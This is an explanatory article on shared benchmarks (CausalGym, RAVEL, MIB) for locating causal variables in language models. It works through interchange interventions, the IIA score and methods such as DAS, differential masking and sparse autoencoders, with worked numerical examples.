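# Shared benchmark suites for localizing causal variables in language models

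## Causal variables and how an intervention tests for them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. This often involves localization, which means finding where a language model stores a particular quantity while it processes a prompt. The quantity might be the continent of a city, the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, or the carried digit in a sum. Researchers call it a causal variable when it is part of a hypothesized algorithm for the task, which means the model may represent and use it. They test a candidate location by overwriting it and checking whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

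Many methods exist for locating causal variables in language models. Since 2024, shared benchmark suites, chiefly CausalGym, RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), have let researchers compare these methods on fixed data. All three score methods with some version of the same experiment, the interchange intervention.

### Hidden vectors and sites

The models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer in turn then revises these vectors, which are called hidden vectors. In Llama2-7B, which Huang, Wu and colleagues studied in *RAVEL* (2024), each hidden vector has 4,096 entries.

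Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Leaving out some normalization steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer *l* as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{ffn}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

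Both blocks add to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes its next token from the residual stream at the last position. The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each uses its own weights to pick out information at other positions.

In these models, each token position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which narrows the search for a causal variable. On the prompt "17+25=", no vector before the second number can depend on the 25, so none can encode the carry. The carry can first appear at the second number, and it must reach the last position to affect the answer. A researcher looking for it would therefore pick a layer and one of those positions. The site is the layer and token position (or the attention head) whose hidden vector the researcher intervenes on.

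### Representing a variable and using it

A model represents the carry at some site if one can read the carry from the hidden vector there. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the variable from the vector. The claim that the model *uses* the carry is stronger. It means that if the vector had held a different carry, the answer would have changed in the way arithmetic requires.

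A model can represent a quantity that it doesn't use. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. They also trained BERT, an older language model, to classify whether one sentence follows from another, then compared probes with interventions on it. Probes found the relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but interventions identified only a few locations where the model's representation of that relation affected its output.

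To judge the result of an intervention, researchers need to know what the output should be. They get this from a high-level causal model, which is the hypothesized algorithm written as variables and rules. For two-digit addition, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly the method children learn at school. The variables are the tens digit and the ones digit of each number, the carry, and the digits of the answer. The carry is 1 if the ones digits sum to 10 or more (the paper has "greater than 10", presumably a slip) and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the ones sum with any ten dropped, and the digits before it are the sum of the two tens digits and the carry.

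Specifying the algorithm gives the hypothesis predictions that can fail, without assuming that a language model adds this way. The model may well use another method, and it is far from settled whether current models have a carry variable at all.

### One intervention in full

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with two prompts. The model has to answer the base input, "17+25=". The counterfactual input, "30+47=", which some papers call the source input, supplies a replacement value. An interchange intervention runs the model on the base input while setting one internal part to the value it has on the counterfactual input. The researcher does this once in the algorithm and once in the network.

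| Step | In the algorithm | In the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Get the replacement value | On 30+47, 0+7 = 7, so the carry is 0 | Run the model on "30+47=" and save the chosen features of the residual stream at the second number |
| Start on the base input | On 17+25, 7+5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the ordinary answer is 42 | Run the model on "17+25=" up to the same layer, at the second number |
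| Overwrite | Set the carry to 0 and leave the digits alone | Give the chosen features their saved values and leave the rest of the vector alone |
| Finish | 1+2+0 = 3, and the last digit is still 2, so the answer is 32 | Run the remaining layers and read the answer |

The 32 in the algorithm's column is the expected output. If the language model also produces 32, the pair supports the hypothesis that the chosen features represent the carry.

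The target 32 is useful because it is the wrong answer to both prompts. The model would output 42 if it ignored the intervention, and 77 if it copied the other sum entirely. If the swap had carried over the entire second number, the model would add 17 and 47 and output 64. A wrong output can therefore help show what the features contain, although the benchmark counts it only as a miss.

### Features and featurizers

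Most of the difficulty is in selecting the "chosen features" in the table. Swapping the whole hidden vector at the second number would probably transfer the number 47 along with its ones digit and anything else the model stores there. Swapping a few individual entries of the vector is more selective, but the model may not store one quantity per entry.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden entries are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

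$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and the output is "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The network gets all four cases right.

A researcher can test whether *h*₁ holds the first input by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the counterfactual. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should turn the output to "true". But *h*₁ from the counterfactual is about 0.60 and *h*₂ from the base is about 0.94, so the patched sum is 1.54. This is below 1.8, so the output stays "false" and the test fails. If the researcher first rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are exactly the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives a sum of about 1.88, and the output is "true". The network does hold the first input as a variable, but not in the coordinate that the first test patched.

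A featurizer is an invertible map from a hidden vector to new coordinates, and those new coordinates are the features. Rotating the vector is one example. Doing nothing is another, in which case the features are just the original entries. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap in a general form, which in slightly different notation is

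$$\hat h = F^{-1}\big((I-D)\,F(h_b) + D\,F(h_c)\big).$$

Here *h*_b and *h*_c are the hidden vectors at the site on the base and counterfactual inputs, *F* is the featurizer, *I* is the identity matrix, and *D* is a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each feature to swap and 0 everywhere else. The model continues its run with the new vector in place of *h*_b. If *D* selects every feature, the formula returns *h*_c for any *F*. This is full-vector patching, which involves no learning.

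The methods in the suites differ mainly in *F* and *D*. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace from the outcomes of interventions, differential binary masking (DBM) learns which existing coordinates to swap, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply features learned without labels.

### From single pairs to a score

One matching answer could be luck, so researchers repeat the experiment over many pairs of prompts and report the share that match. This is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

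$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big\{\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\big\}.$$

𝒟 is the set of pairs of a base input *b* and a counterfactual input *c*. The left side of the equation in braces is the expected output: what the high-level causal model 𝓗 gives on *b* when the variable *X* has its value from *c*. The right side is what the language model 𝓝 gives on *b* when the features Π have their values from *c*. The indicator **1** is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't. (The formula in Mueller and colleagues is a plain sum, but the scores they report are proportions.)

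If the causal model and the network agreed for every possible pair of inputs, each change to the variable would have an exact counterpart in the network. Trained networks rarely match the causal model this fully, as Geiger and colleagues note in their paper on the rotated network, so IIA is used to measure how closely they match it.

How strict a test IIA is depends heavily on the pairs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in the extreme case, where the base and the counterfactual are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just the model's ordinary accuracy. A pair of different sums with the same carry is hardly a harder test, because the expected output is still the ordinary answer to the base prompt, so an intervention on a useless feature passes. Geiger and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by singling out "impactful" pairs, where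 the intervention on the algorithm changes the output. An IIA of, say, 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pairs were impactful.

### Why the replacement value comes from a real prompt

The second prompt supplies values for the features from a case where the carry is known. The features take the values they have on 30+47, where the carry is 0, so the algorithm has an expected output to compare with the model's. Setting the features to zero or adding random noise to them would be simpler, and can show that a site matters, but can't show that it holds the carry. Neither "zero in these coordinates" nor noise is a value that a carry can take, so the algorithm has no expected output for these interventions.

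Artificial values may also push the model into states in which it doesn't work normally. Huang and colleagues observe that most conceivable interventions set a representation to values that no input ever produces. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) provides some evidence that this matters in practice. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted them either by adding noise to the vectors of the landmark's tokens or by substituting another landmark, such as the Colosseum. They then restored the original feed-forward outputs a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was barely noticeable with a real landmark. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a real landmark.

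Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms, but they call their evidence tentative, and on certain arithmetic tasks in another model the real replacement gave the sharper peak. They also added the noise to the run they were repairing and patched in clean values, so the experiment bears more on abnormal states in general than on noisy replacement values. Still, two reasonable-looking procedures pointed to different places in the same model, which is a problem for anyone trying to localize something.

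Taking the new values from a real second prompt reduces the risk of creating a vector that no prompt produces, but doesn't eliminate it. When only some of the features change, the patched vector mixes two natural vectors, and the mixture may not be natural. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural vectors that all lie within a circle of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the point at the far right edge with the vertical coordinate of the point at the very top gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They measured shifts away from the natural vectors in language models for several common intervention methods, including DAS and SAEs.

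Such a shift is harmless if the later layers don't respond to it. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts but happens to produce the expected output, because the test then confirms a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues note that finding a shift doesn't by itself invalidate a method. IIA can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on outputs.

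### Why researchers keep only the examples the model gets right

Before scoring, researchers usually discard the prompts that the language model answers wrongly. Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the model fails on the base input or on any of its counterfactual inputs. The high-level causal model always adds correctly, so it predicts 32 when the carry in 17+25 is flipped to 0. If the language model's ordinary answer is 43, an intervention that flips the carry perfectly may well produce 33, and the test will count a miss that has nothing to do with the site. An error on the counterfactual input is also a problem, because the vector taken from it may not contain a carry of 0.

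Huang and colleagues also filter out wrong predictions. They say they want to understand why models succeed, and to avoid worrying that methods might have different biases on wrong predictions. As a result, the scores don't show how a model goes wrong. The filter also removes many more examples for some models than for others. On MIB's addition questions, Llama-3.1 8B is right 96% of the time and Gemma-2 2B 65%. If errors on the two prompts of a pair were independent, the filter would keep about 92% of the pairs for Llama and about 42% for Gemma, so the two models' scores would describe rather different portions of the task.

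### Every method with its own test

All of this was available by 2023, but researchers still couldn't say which localization method was best. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues tested its interventions on a dataset of artificial sentences full of quantifiers and negations. It reported the size of the largest group of examples, out of 1,000, in which every pair passed in both directions. When DAS appeared in 2023, Geiger and colleagues tested it on a puzzle about whether two pairs of objects match and on a dataset about word meanings. They reported an IIA of 100% on both, so no later method could score higher on those tasks. They also compared DAS with searches over groups of individual neurons, but only on the same two tasks.

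Zhang and Nanda found that, across the field, each paper tended to have its own way of producing the second prompt and its own metric. This is a problem because their experiments show that these choices can change the result. Mueller and colleagues likewise criticize "ad hoc evaluations". Featurizers should in theory have a clear advantage over selecting neurons, but as late as 2024 Huang and colleagues wrote that the methods "have not been benchmarked".

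## The localization methods that the suites compare

The methods differ in what they swap and in the data they learn from. Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders need only hidden vectors, while probes also need the variable's value for each prompt. Masks and DAS need the expected output for each pair of prompts, so they train on the same kind of example that the benchmark uses to score them.

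### Full-vector patching

Full-vector patching swaps the entire activation vector at a site and requires no training. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues trace the interchange intervention to work from 2020.

Full-vector patching can't separate two variables that the model stores at the same site. In MIB's multiple-choice task, the hypothesized algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the right answer is the fourth, while the counterfactual prompt labels them W to Z and the right answer is the second. Swapping the position should produce B, and swapping the letter should produce X. Patching the full vector at a given site produces a single output, so on this pair it can match the expected output for at most one of the two variables.

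### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical technique that finds the direction along which a collection of hidden vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The resulting components are perpendicular unit vectors **p**₁, …, **p**_n, one for each dimension. As a featurizer, PCA represents a hidden vector by its coordinates along these components. An intervention then swaps some of the coordinates and converts the result back into a hidden vector.

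PCA does not use the variable's value. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues ran it on the hidden vectors of the training prompts, after scaling every entry to mean 0 and variance 1. They undid the scaling after the swap.

A variable the model uses may not account for much of the variation. A carry takes only two values, and its effect on the vector could be small compared with the differences between one number and another. The components are also unlabeled, so the researcher needs a second step to decide which of them to swap. In RAVEL, that step mostly picked the leading components, regardless of how many it selected. For most attributes, the largest selection gave the best result, which suggests that PCA had not concentrated the attribute in a few components.

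PCA also needs many vectors, because a hundred prompts can't determine thousands of perpendicular directions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this is why PCA did badly on their smallest dataset.

### Linear probes

A linear probe scores each possible value of the variable with a weighted sum of the hidden vector's entries. Training uses hidden vectors labeled with the right value, such as "Europe" for a prompt about Paris, and adjusts the weights until the right value tends to get the highest score.

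The weights of a trained probe give directions that one could swap, but an ordinary probe may miss some of the relevant ones. If the model stores the continent along two directions, a probe can score well by reading only one, and swapping that one leaves the old value in the other.

RAVEL uses an adversarial version that deals with this, the relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP). Ravfogel and colleagues published it in 2022 as a way to erase a concept from a model's representations. Its objective is

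$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{W}\ \sum_{x} \text{CE}\big(\theta^{\top}(I - W^{\top}W)\,h_x,\ A_x\big).$$

The rows of *W* are *k* perpendicular unit vectors, and multiplying the hidden vector *h* by *I* − *W*ᵀ*W* removes its components along them. CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label *A*. Training adjusts the classifier θ to predict the attribute from what remains, and adjusts *W* to prevent this. If training succeeds, the *k* directions contain all the information about the attribute that a linear classifier could have used. The intervention swaps the coordinates along those directions. Huang and colleagues tried values of *k* from 32 to 2,048 and kept the value that performed best on separate development data. This value was usually 32 or 128 when a linear classifier could predict the attribute well.

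Learning from labels works poorly when a variable has many values. At layer 7 of Llama2-7B, a linear classifier gave the right continent for 96% of cities it had not seen in training, but the right latitude for only 18%. It gave the right past tense for 0% of unseen verbs, presumably because nearly every verb has its own past tense and the correct label never occurred in training.

The adversarial version is still a probe. Its training never runs the model on an altered vector, so the probe may find directions that the model doesn't use.

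### Differential binary masking

A mask is a row of switches, one per coordinate, that determine which coordinates to swap. Testing every setting is impractical even for small models, since there are over 100 billion ways to choose four units out of 1,300. Differential binary masking (DBM) lets each switch take values between 0 and 1 during training, so that gradient descent can adjust all of them together. It then rounds each switch to on or off.

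The technique began as a way to find which words of an input a model could do without. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to mask as many words as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. They replaced each masked word with a learned vector, because a vector of zeros might itself carry information.

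In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) applied the mask to individual units. They aimed to flip the model's output, for instance from a singular verb to a plural one, and added a penalty for changing its other predictions. In an older type of language model with 1,300 hidden units, changing about five of them flipped the verb in 89% of cases. But they still learned the replacement values, so the units might never take those values on a real prompt.

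In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) took the replacement values from a second prompt, which turned mask training into a series of interchange interventions. They masked whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, of which LLaMA-13B has 1,640. The prompts assigned numbers to two letters and asked for a sum or a difference. They wanted to find the parts of the model that fetch the number assigned to *x*.

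Davies and colleagues trained the mask on two kinds of prompt pair. In the first, the second prompt assigned a different number to *x*, and the swap had to change the answer to that of the second prompt. In the other, the second prompt switched a plus sign to a minus or the reverse, and the swap had to leave the answer unchanged, since the model has to fetch the same number either way. When trained on both kinds, the mask selected nine heads and one feed-forward block, and the swap had the intended effect on 84% of new pairs of the first kind and 82% of the second. When trained on only the first kind, it selected ten feed-forward blocks, mostly in late layers, and the swap had the intended effect on 93% of the first kind but 11% of the second. They suggest that those blocks write the finished answer. A mask trained only on pairs where the answer should change can therefore succeed by moving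 the answer itself.

RAVEL applies the mask to the entries of a single hidden vector. The training loss and the patched vector are

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{\hat h}(b),\ y\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1, \qquad \hat h = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\circ h_b + \sigma(m/T)\circ h_c.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the expected output *y* and the model's output on the base input with the patched vector. The vector *m* has one trainable number per coordinate, the function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. If σ gives 0.3 for a coordinate, the patched coordinate is 30% counterfactual and 70% base.

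The temperature *T* falls during training, which pushes the switches towards 0 or 1. A trainable value of 0.05 gives a switch of 0.51 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01. Mueller and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01, while Huang and colleagues lower it from 0.01 to 10⁻⁷. In RAVEL, a coordinate counts as selected if its switch ends within a small margin of 1.

The term with λ is there to keep the number of selected coordinates small. As printed, it pulls the entries of *m* towards 0, where a switch is half open, but the selection rule then treats such a switch as off. Huang and colleagues found that a λ of about 0.001 worked best. MIB leaves the term out, so only the loss on expected outputs limits how many coordinates the mask selects. (Mueller and colleagues expand DBM as "desiderata-based masking" in one place and as differential binary masking in another.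 The method is the same.)

### A swap by hand, along an axis and along a rotated direction

DBM can choose only among the coordinates it starts with. This fails, for example, when a hidden vector has two entries and the model stores one variable along the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and another along the perpendicular direction *v* = (−0.8, 0.6). The value of each variable is the hidden vector's coordinate along that variable's direction.

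Suppose the base vector is (2, 1) and the counterfactual vector is (1, 3). On the base, the first variable is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and the second is −0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = −1. On the counterfactual, they are 3 and 1. A correct swap of the first variable should therefore set it to 3 and leave the second at −1.

Swapping along an axis means copying one entry. Copying the first entry from the counterfactual changes the vector to (1, 1), which gives 1.4 for the first variable and −0.2 for the second. The first variable now has a value it had on neither prompt, and the second has changed too.

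Swapping along *u* moves the base vector in that direction until its coordinate is 3. The coordinate has to rise by 1, so the new vector is (2, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8). The first variable is now 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3, and the second, which should not change, is still −0.8 × 2.6 + 0.6 × 1.8 = −1.

| What the intervention swaps | Patched vector | First variable | Second variable |
|---|---|---|---|
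| Nothing | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| First entry | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Second entry | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Both entries (full-vector patching) | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| The coordinate along *u* | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | −1 |

The first four rows are all the on-off masks that exist for two entries, and none of them gives 3 and −1.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds directions such as *u* by training. It starts from a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and uses it to rotate the hidden vector into new coordinates *Q*ᵀ*h*. The intervention swaps the first *k* of these coordinates and rotates back. If *W* holds the first *k* columns of *Q* as its rows, the patched vector is

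$$\hat h = (I - W^{\top}W)\,h_b + W^{\top}W\,h_c.$$

This is the same calculation as in the last row of the table, with *k* directions instead of one. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the expected output. If the model gives the expected answer a probability of 10% after a swap, the loss for that pair is 2.3, and at 80% it is 0.22. Training changes only the directions, while the language model's weights and the high-level causal model stay frozen.

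Gradient descent works here because the output varies smoothly as the direction turns. In the rotated two-input network above, swapping along a direction at 10 degrees to the first axis gives a patched sum of 1.74, between the 1.54 of the unrotated swap and the 1.88 of the correct one. The answer flips only when the sum passes 1.8, but the sum rises well before then, so gradient descent can use the loss to find which way to turn. A perfect score doesn't determine the direction exactly. In this network, any angle from about 14 to 23 degrees gives an IIA of 100% over all 16 pairs of inputs.

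The main setting to choose in DAS is *k*, the number of directions. Too few may miss part of the variable, and too many may include other information. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that for a hidden vector with 1,024 entries, one should in principle run DAS for every *k* from 1 to 1,024. Their variant, Boundless DAS, learns *k*. It places adjustable boundaries among the rotated coordinates and swaps the coordinates that fall between them. The boundaries start out blurred so that gradient descent can move them, and they sharpen as a temperature parameter is lowered. Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of saying whether a price lay between two bounds.

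Boundless DAS trains the whole rotation matrix, which for Alpaca's hidden vectors has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. RAVEL and MIB fix *k* in advance and train only *k* directions, which means learning about half a million numbers when *k* is 128. Huang and colleagues tried the same four sizes as for the adversarial probe and found that 512 or 2,048 worked better for most attributes. Mueller and colleagues set *k* by hand, using 16 for the carry and for the position of the right option, an eighth of the vector's dimensions for the attributes of cities, and half for the answer letter. They didn't search these settings exhaustively, so a different *k* might score higher.

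On the puzzle about two pairs of objects, where DAS reached its perfect score, the best group of neurons from a brute-force search reached an IIA of only 60%. But Geiger and colleagues reported the best of three DAS runs and measured it on the training data, which is an easier test than held-out data for a method with so many trainable parameters.

A subspace with a high IIA may hold something simpler than the hypothesized variable. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace of BERT's hidden vector that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The model had stored the pair of words there, and a later layer could work out the relation. The corresponding test failed in the puzzle network, which suggests that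 this network did store whether two objects were equal.

Given enough dimensions, DAS can also find directions that steer a network that has never learned the variable. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which solve the puzzle only at chance, and took this as a check that DAS doesn't create new behaviour out of random structure. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden vector was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-entry input. As a control, Wu and colleagues also trained DAS at the token just before the price, where the model can't yet compare the price with the bounds. They also replaced the trained rotation with a random one, which gave an IIA of about 0.5 or 0.6 depending on the hypothesis.

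Like DBM, DAS depends on its training pairs. If the pairs only include cases where the answer should change, training doesn't penalize DAS for also changing other variables. RAVEL's multi-task versions of DAS and DBM add pairs where the answer should stay the same.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular in interpretability in 2023. An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden vector into a long list of features, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the vector from them:

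$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\big), \qquad \tilde h = W_2 f + b_2.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to 0, and the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the vectors *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned. Huang and colleagues train them on the loss

$$\sum_{h}\ \lVert h - \tilde h\rVert_2 + \lVert f\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes large feature values, which drives most features to exactly 0. This is intended to make each of the few active features represent a single concept. An intervention replaces the values of some features with their values on the counterfactual input and decodes the result.

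SAEs train on ordinary text, without labels or swaps. For each type of entity in RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained an SAE on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention such an entity. Each SAE had 16,384 features for vectors of 4,096 entries. One pass over the data took about 100 seconds, because the training doesn't send gradients through the language model. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues used two public collections of SAEs, GemmaScope and LlamaScope. The SAE results in RAVEL and MIB therefore come from quite different autoencoders.

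SAEs are trained without reference to the task, so a given variable need not correspond to one feature or a small group of them. The other featurizers use rotations, which are exactly invertible, but an SAE decoder's output *h̃* usually differs from the original vector *h*. The difference *e* = *h* − *h̃* is the reconstruction error.

RAVEL ignores the error and passes the decoder's output to the next layer. The intervention then alters the vector even when it swaps no features at all. MIB adds the base input's error back after decoding. If *f*′ is the list of features after the swap, this gives

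$$\hat h = W_2 f' + b_2 + e_b = h_b + W_2(f' - f_b),$$

so the vector changes only through the features that the intervention swaps. The vectors from the worked example show the difference. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the base vector (2, 1) as (1.8, 1.1) and the counterfactual vector (1, 3) as (1.1, 2.7). The base error is then (0.2, −0.1).

| Treatment of the error | Patched vector with no features swapped | Patched vector with all features swapped |
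|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | (1.8, 1.1) | (1.1, 2.7) |
| Add the base error back | (2, 1) | (1.3, 2.6) |

When the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, swapping no features returns the base vector exactly. But swapping every feature doesn't return the exact counterfactual vector, whether or not the error is added back. In MIB, any part of the variable that the SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its base value, whichever features are swapped. In RAVEL, a low score may come from errors in reconstructing the vector as well as from poor features.

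### Choosing among features learned without labels

PCA and SAEs produce thousands of features but don't show which ones hold the continent or the carry. RAVEL selects features by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute from them, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the weights to 0. It then swaps the features whose weight exceeds a small threshold. The selection requires labels but no interventions, so, like a probe, it can pick features that the model doesn't use. The penalty can add to the problem of second copies, because a classifier that already reads the continent from one feature gains little by weighting another that contains the same information.

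MIB selects features by training a DBM mask over them on prompt pairs and their expected outputs. A feature stays selected if swapping it helps produce the expected output.

Huang and colleagues list the supervision for PCA and SAEs as "None", which is true of the features, but the classifier that selects among them needs attribute labels. DAS needs no separate selection because it builds its directions for the target variable. When DAS beats an SAE in RAVEL, the cause could therefore be better features or a better way of choosing them. MIB trains the same kind of mask on raw coordinates, principal components and SAE features, so it can compare these three sets of features under one selection rule.

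### Supervision and free settings

Every method also requires a choice of site, which the table leaves out.

| Method | Supervision | Free settings |
|---|---|---|
| Full-vector patching | None | None |
| PCA with a sparse classifier (RAVEL) | None for the components, variable labels for the selection | Strength of the L1 penalty, weight threshold |
| PCA with a mask (MIB) | None for the components, expected outputs after intervention for the selection | Temperature schedule, learning rate |
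| Adversarial probe (RAVEL) | Variable labels | Number of directions *k*, number of training iterations |
| DBM on raw coordinates | Expected outputs after intervention | Temperature schedule, learning rate; in RAVEL also the sparsity weight λ and the selection threshold |
| DAS | Expected outputs after intervention | Number of directions *k*, learning rate |
| Boundless DAS | Expected outputs after intervention | Temperature schedule, learning rate |
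| SAE with a sparse classifier (RAVEL) | None for the features, variable labels for the selection | Number of features, training text, strength of the classifier's L1 penalty, weight threshold |
| SAE with a mask (MIB) | None for the features, expected outputs after intervention for the selection | Choice of public SAE, temperature schedule, learning rate |

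## CausalGym: grammatical sentence pairs and a log-odds score

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, February 2024) was the first of the three suites. It compared seven ways of finding a direction in a model's hidden vectors that controls one grammatical choice, such as whether the next word is "is" or "are". In each task, the causal variable has only two values, and the high-level causal model has a single rule, which determines the next word from the variable.

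### Where the tasks come from

CausalGym takes its tasks from SyntaxGym, a 2020 collection of English sentences for testing what grammar language models have learned. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach, which borrows from psycholinguistic experiments. The sentences in a set share most of their words but differ in a feature that determines whether a given continuation is grammatical. Researchers then compare surprisals. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it in context.

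One SyntaxGym item on subject–verb agreement has four versions:

- The author near the senators is good.
- The author near the senators are good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator is good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator are good.

A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are" after "author", and the reverse after "authors". This tests only behaviour, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know how a model carries the subject's number forward to the verb. They therefore kept the two grammatical versions and turned them into a pair of prompts with different next words. They also kept "senators" in both prompts instead of changing it to "senator", so that the prompts differ only in the subject.

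SyntaxGym was too small for training, with fewer than 50 items in each test suite. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) puts the number at around 20 to 40 per pattern, compared with 1,000 in BLiMP, another grammar benchmark. Arora and colleagues still preferred SyntaxGym because its sentences already follow templates, which made it easy to build pairs in which both sentences are grammatical.

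Each template has slots, such as the subject, the preposition and the second noun. To make a pair, the program picks two different types (here singular and plural) and draws a subject and a verb of each type. It then draws one option for each remaining slot and uses it in both prompts. Mixing options from different items gives many more sentences than SyntaxGym contained. Arora and colleagues manually removed options that would have made the grammar doubtful.

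SyntaxGym had 33 test suites. Arora and colleagues dropped two that didn't yield grammatical pairs and merged six on words like "himself" into three, which left 28. They then added one task on choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

| Group | Number of tasks | What the model has to track | Example, with the two next words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The number or gender of the subject | The guard/guards behind the managers → is/are |
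| Licensing | 7 | Whether an earlier word permits a later one | No/The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → any/some |
| Garden-path effects | 6 | The structure of a sentence that is easy to misread at first | As the criminal slept/shot the woman → was/for |
| Gross syntactic state | 4 | Whether the sentence opened with a subordinate clause | While the/The lawyers lost the plans → they/. |
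| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | Mostly whether an earlier question word requires a gap later on | I know that/what the uncle grabbed → him/. |

### One pair and its score

Suppose the base input is "The author near the senators" and the counterfactual input is "The authors near the senators". The model should continue the base with "is" and the counterfactual with "are". An intervention succeeds if it makes the model continue the base with "are". The expected output is therefore always the ordinary answer to the counterfactual prompt, unlike the 32 in the addition example, which was the answer to neither prompt.

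CausalGym measures how far the intervention shifts the odds between the two words. With *y*_b for the base word, *y*_c for the counterfactual word, *p* for the model's ordinary probabilities and *p̂* for its probabilities after the intervention, the log odds ratio is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_c\mid b)}\cdot\frac{\hat p(y_c\mid b,c)}{\hat p(y_b\mid b,c)}\right).$$

Suppose that before the intervention the model gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" 0.03, so the odds are 20 to 1 for "is". After the intervention it gives "is" 0.10 and "are" 0.40, so the odds are 4 to 1 for "are". The product of the two odds is 80, and its natural logarithm is 4.38. The table compares this with other invented outcomes on the same prompt, and with a simple accuracy measure based only on which of the two words is more likely.

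| Outcome | Probability of "is" | Probability of "are" | Log odds ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0 | Miss |
| Small shift | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.59 | Miss |
| Shift from the example | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.38 | Hit |
| Very large shift | 0.0009 | 0.90 | 9.90 | Hit |

Accuracy is the same for the last two rows and does not register the small shift. The log odds ratio is more sensitive, which helps when a direction carries only part of the variable. But it has no upper limit, so a method's score can keep rising after the answer has flipped. If the real plural prompt gave odds of 25 to 1 for "are", replacing the entire base prompt with it would score log(20 × 25), or 6.21. The intervention in the last row would score higher because it produces higher odds for "are" than the plural prompt does.

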